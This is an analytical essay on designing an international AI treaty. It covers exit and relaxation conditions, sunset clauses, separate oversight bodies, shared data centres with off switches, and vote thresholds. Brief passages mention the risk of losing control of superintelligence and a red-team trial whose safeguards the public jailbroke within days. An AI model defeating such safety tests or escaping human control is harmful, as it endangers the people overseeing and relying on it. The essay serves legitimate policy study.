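The most important disagreement is probably about whether the leading developer's advantage will grow once AI does most of the research. If it does, today's close race may end suddenly with one winner, and a treaty that keeps several countries level could spread power more widely than having no treaty. If companies instead keep overtaking one another every few weeks, a treaty could create an authority that wasn't needed to prevent a monopoly. The treaty would then have to be justified by the risk of losing control of AI.

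Someone who becomes more optimistic about alignment should worry less about losing control of AI and more about who will control it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the winner of the race to build one will not rule anyone, and the main danger of racing is extinction. Extinction is less likely if control turns out to be easy, but a dictator could then rely on AI to carry out his orders.

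People also differ over which governments they trust. An American who expects US elections and courts to survive advanced AI has some reason to prefer a US-led coalition. Someone who doubts this, or who lives elsewhere, has more reason to want a second power able to resist that coalition. Those who think a Chinese lead would be a disaster may accept a freeze but reject Plan A.

The comparison also depends on which treaty governments would adopt. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20%, and he sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. A campaign for a treaty may more often produce something else. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's point that restraint could shift influence over AI from companies to governments, and perhaps especially to their militaries. If the campaign persuaded Washington that AI was too dangerous for private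 companies, but not that the US should share control with Beijing, the result could be a single national project with no domestic rivals or foreign inspectors.

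## Can a treaty be written to keep its decision-makers in check?

Even if several governments shared control of a treaty, its officials might abuse their powers or keep them too long. Drafters could set an end date, let members leave, divide the work among separate bodies, require those bodies to publish their decisions, limit what inspectors see, or choose voting rules that stop one state from deciding alone. Several of these safeguards would also make the treaty easier to break.

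### How existing treaties end

Supporters of an AI treaty have written much more about imposing limits than about lifting them. In July 2026 Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, tried to fill this gap. He assumed that China and the members of NATO had agreed to a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft. In his scenario, some countries outside the agreement could still do a little frontier development, and no member could shut down another's data centres, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

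Members could lift such limits gradually by raising the cap. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for any event that permits an increase. He looked for similar conditions in eight earlier cases and found no treaty that specified an achievement that would end it. Most only set a duration or a procedure for an unhappy member to leave.

| Agreement | Intended duration | How a member could leave | Who used the exit |
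|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, without giving a reason | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | By citing extraordinary events | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty on missile defences (1972) | Unlimited | By citing extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice and a statement to the UN Security Council | Nobody |
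| Ozone agreements (1985 and 1987) | No end date | After four years, with a year's notice | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | After three years, with a year's notice | United States, twice |
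| Treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, but not during a war | Nobody |

Clauses that let a state withdraw from a treaty because of extraordinary events are easy to use, because each government decides for itself whether such events have occurred. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, arguing that it hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

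A treaty could leave out the exit clause, as the UN Charter does. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member could then leave only if every member consented, if the parties had meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implied it. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw might also release a member. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. Leaving out the clause might help a treaty last, but it would give a member that suffered abuse few lawful ways out.

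### What would show that AI was safe enough?

Finke judges conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits by four criteria. An accurate condition reflects the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or when someone wants to keep the limits after the danger has passed. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether developers have met it. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves governments a plausible way out when they change their minds. It has precedent if earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

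He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
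| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but danger does not fall just because time passes. Companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the final months preparing for a race. An absence of incidents is also poor evidence that lifting the limits is safe, since the systems in use would be weaker than the ones the treaty forbids. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke's medium grade for accuracy seems too high here.

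Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition he rates highly for accuracy. But it is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. For example, members could ask an expert council how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years if they lifted the limits. But governments might accept more or less risk than the experts, or give more weight to unemployment. The council's members would also gain more power over everyone else as their answer counted for more.

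A narrower test would leave the experts less discretion. Before raising the cap, members might require a capable model that gives no harmful answers even when people try to trick it. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had raised the cap after the first trial would have acted too soon. Finke also considers mathematical proofs of safety and complete explanations of how a model produces its answers, but researchers cannot yet supply either for frontier models.

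Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt they propose, including alignment research with a years-long record of success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Leaders could add others, such as solutions to unemployment or concentrated power. Every extra condition would give officials another reason to keep the limits. If they had to wait for a solution to concentrated power, officials who had gained great power from the treaty would be judging whether anyone had too much.

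Carlsmith would let the standard for approval change with circumstances. If secret projects were catching up, it might be sensible to approve a lawful system on weaker evidence of safety than before. A treaty that fixed its conditions in advance could not easily adjust in this way.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Nobody can yet write a good condition for raising the cap, so Finke would postpone the task. His agreement would last five years, during which members would set up an organisation to propose conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption to society. If members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

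Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed themselves to research and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so he would impose limits at once and decide later how to lift them.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI.

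This design gives officials little chance to entrench themselves, because the new organisation could propose conditions but not impose them. It is unknown whether the conditions would be any good, because nobody has written them. Finke therefore cannot grade their accuracy, which is his most important criterion.

A larger weakness is that the limits end if members disagree, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait. The agreement would have 33 parties: China and NATO's 32 members. If each had a 99% chance of accepting the conditions, independently of the others, all 33 would accept about 72% of the time. At 95% each, they would all accept about 18% of the time. Small allies would probably follow the United States, so the real odds may be better, but any one government could still refuse. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough.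 That would make agreement easier by giving the group more power over everyone else.

In the MIRI draft, by contrast, disagreement keeps the limits in place. They have no end date and last until the United States and China agree to change them, so either government could keep them in force for the whole world. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but only those two governments could act on what they heard.

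### Expiry dates

Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as a way to prevent entrenchment. Under such a clause, a power ends on a set date unless members renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. This is a good safeguard against officials who sincerely decide every year that it is safer to wait a little longer. It would help much less against officials who could cut off chip supplies to any government that voted against renewal.

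Frequent renewal votes also make a treaty more likely to collapse. Suppose a treaty has a 90% chance of surviving each vote. If members vote every ten years, it has a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, because it has to survive only one vote in that time. With votes every five years, the chance is 73%, and with votes every two years it is 39%. But under ten-year terms, members might have to wait almost a decade to end a treaty that officials were abusing.

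### Separate bodies

Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies. One could set the limits, another could inspect data centres, and a third could hear complaints. Anyone who wanted to abuse the treaty would then have to control all three. This works only if different people appoint them.

Scher and colleagues list multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as ways to reduce the risk of abuse. Their draft includes some useful limits. It allows no more than 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and the inspected government would help choose the inspectors. But the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would appoint the technical body's director, approve the inspections, settle disputes and review any use of force.

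Suppose the United States bombed a data centre in a small country, and the country complained that the attack was unnecessary. The Council would review the complaint, but since it acts only by consensus, the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. An independent court could at least make such a finding public. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, although a great power might ignore the court's judgment.

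Drafters would also want to separate the people who approve new systems from those who build them. Rival states find this hard because foreign examiners could leak their secrets. A halt avoids this problem while nobody is building frontier systems. But the problem could return when the halt ends, since Scher and colleagues suggest a global development project as one condition for ending it.

Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single state. If a treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limits in force by refusing. Governments running the project would want its results, so they would be poor judges of whether its next system was safe.

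### Publication and privacy

A treaty could require officials to publish every request for chips or training runs, along with their decision and reasons. This would help outsiders see whether officials were favouring their friends. A company whose request was refused could then show that officials had approved a similar rival's.

The MIRI draft leaves much of this to the technical body's director, who could publish details of the body's reviews of AI models if doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. The United States and China would receive everything the body collected. The draft requires more openness about the use of force. A state that attacked or sabotaged a project would have to publish, as soon as security permitted, its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping.

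Whistleblowers could reveal what officials left out. The draft would protect people who report violations of the agreement or activities that pose a serious risk of extinction, and it would cancel contracts that forbid them to speak. It is less clear whether the draft would protect an inspector who revealed that colleagues were spying on an opposition party. Drafters could fix this by making abuse of inspection powers a violation of the agreement.

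Privacy-preserving checks, such as slow connections between chips or software that reports only suspected violations, would protect users from surveillance by giving officials less information to abuse. Officials could still deny users chips, and a published formula for allocating chips would be a better safeguard against that.

Such checks are least adequate when a treaty restricts research. Carlsmith expects the surveillance needed to enforce such restrictions to be frightening, even if AI systems helped protect people's privacy.

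### Shared data centres with several off switches

A more ambitious design would put most of the world's frontier compute in a few shared facilities run by an international organisation. The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. The facilities would be built far from cities, so that if the organisation itself went wrong, a state with suitable weapons could destroy them without killing many people.

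This would make it harder for one enforcer to become too strong to resist. Members would also share the technology the facilities produced, so they would have less reason to hide their methods from one another. But the design would create a single dominant project, and the organisation running it would both build AI and decide what was safe.

Off switches work better against open abuse than hidden abuse, because members have to notice a problem before they can stop it. They could also be used for blackmail. Once hospitals and businesses depended on the facilities, a minority could threaten to turn the facilities off to win a concession on trade or territory. Only a few states have the weapons for the last resort, so the strongest military powers would still have more influence than the rest.

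Scher and colleagues mention a simpler arrangement in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. This is meant to discourage either country from leaving, but it would also discourage a government that had a good reason to leave, such as the other side's misuse of the treaty.

### How should members vote?

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% of the world's AI compute. The first three figures are Nicolas Miailhe's for the United States, China and the European Union, and D stands for everyone else. If votes are proportional to compute, a state's influence depends on the share of votes needed to pass a decision.

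| Share of compute needed | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 51–75% | A alone | A |
| 76–80% | A with any other state | A, or the other three together |
| 81–85% | A with B, or A with both C and D | A, or B with either C or D |
| 86–90% | A with B | A or B |
| 91–95% | A and B with either C or D | A or B, or C and D together |
| 96–100% | All four together | Any state |

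A simple majority lets A decide everything alone. A threshold just above 85% gives A and B a veto each and leaves C and D with no influence, because A and B can pass anything together. Above 90%, C and D matter again, because A and B need the support of at least one of them.

Suppose a treaty has four member states, and state A has three quarters of the compute. If each state has one vote, B, C and D form a majority and could order A to close a data centre. A would probably refuse to join such a treaty, or refuse to obey it.

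A double majority would require three of the four states and more than half of the compute. A could block any decision but would need two partners to pass one. B would have no veto, because A, C and D could outvote it. If A is the United States and B is China, the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept this. Raising the compute requirement to 86% would give B a veto as well. Every decision would then need A, B and at least one small state, so C and D could block it together. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule similarly requires support from most of the richer and most of the poorer countries.

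The allocation of votes also affects who could switch off shared data centres. If votes were proportional to compute and a 30% minority could halt the work, A could do so alone, but B, C and D could not even together, because their combined share is 25%. With one vote per state, any two of the four could halt it.

### Easy to leave or hard to break

Vetoes limit what a treaty's officials can do, but they also protect whatever rule is already in force, as the consensus rule does in Antarctica. If two members each have a veto, either could stop the others from lowering a compute cap as AI methods improve, or from raising it after AI had become safe.

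Drafters could let a simple majority lower the cap but require a large majority to raise it, so that members could tighten the limits as methods improve. But a minority could then block any loosening indefinitely. An expiry date would prevent this, but if renewal also needed a large majority, a minority that wanted to race could end the treaty.

Rules for leaving involve a similar choice. Under Finke's terms, a mistreated country could leave in four months without having to give up its data centres, but a country that had decided to build superintelligence could do the same. Scher and colleagues want to make leaving difficult because one departure could set off others, so their draft makes a departing country wait 12 months and give up its large chip clusters. If that country later worked towards superintelligence, other states could still attack its projects. A country that left because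 the United States and China were abusing their position would lose its large chip clusters and remain exposed to attack by those two countries, so its right to leave would do little to restrain them.

Such rules would also fall hardest on the countries whose departure mattered least. A country without large data centres or chip factories could leave without starting a race, so a treaty could let it leave on easy terms. The United States or China could restart the race quickly, but nobody could easily make either of them surrender its chips before leaving.

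A treaty could let its officials' powers expire sooner than its limits on AI. The compute cap and the register of chips might last until members agreed to change them, while the powers to search offices and question researchers might lapse every two years unless a broad majority renewed them. If a renewal failed, the treaty would survive and inspectors could still count chips, but they would lose their most intrusive powers. This would suit an agreement that lasted a few years and relied mainly on chip controls. It would suit a halt of several decades less well, because inspectors would also have to police research, and any lapse in their powers would give secret projects time to work unobserved.
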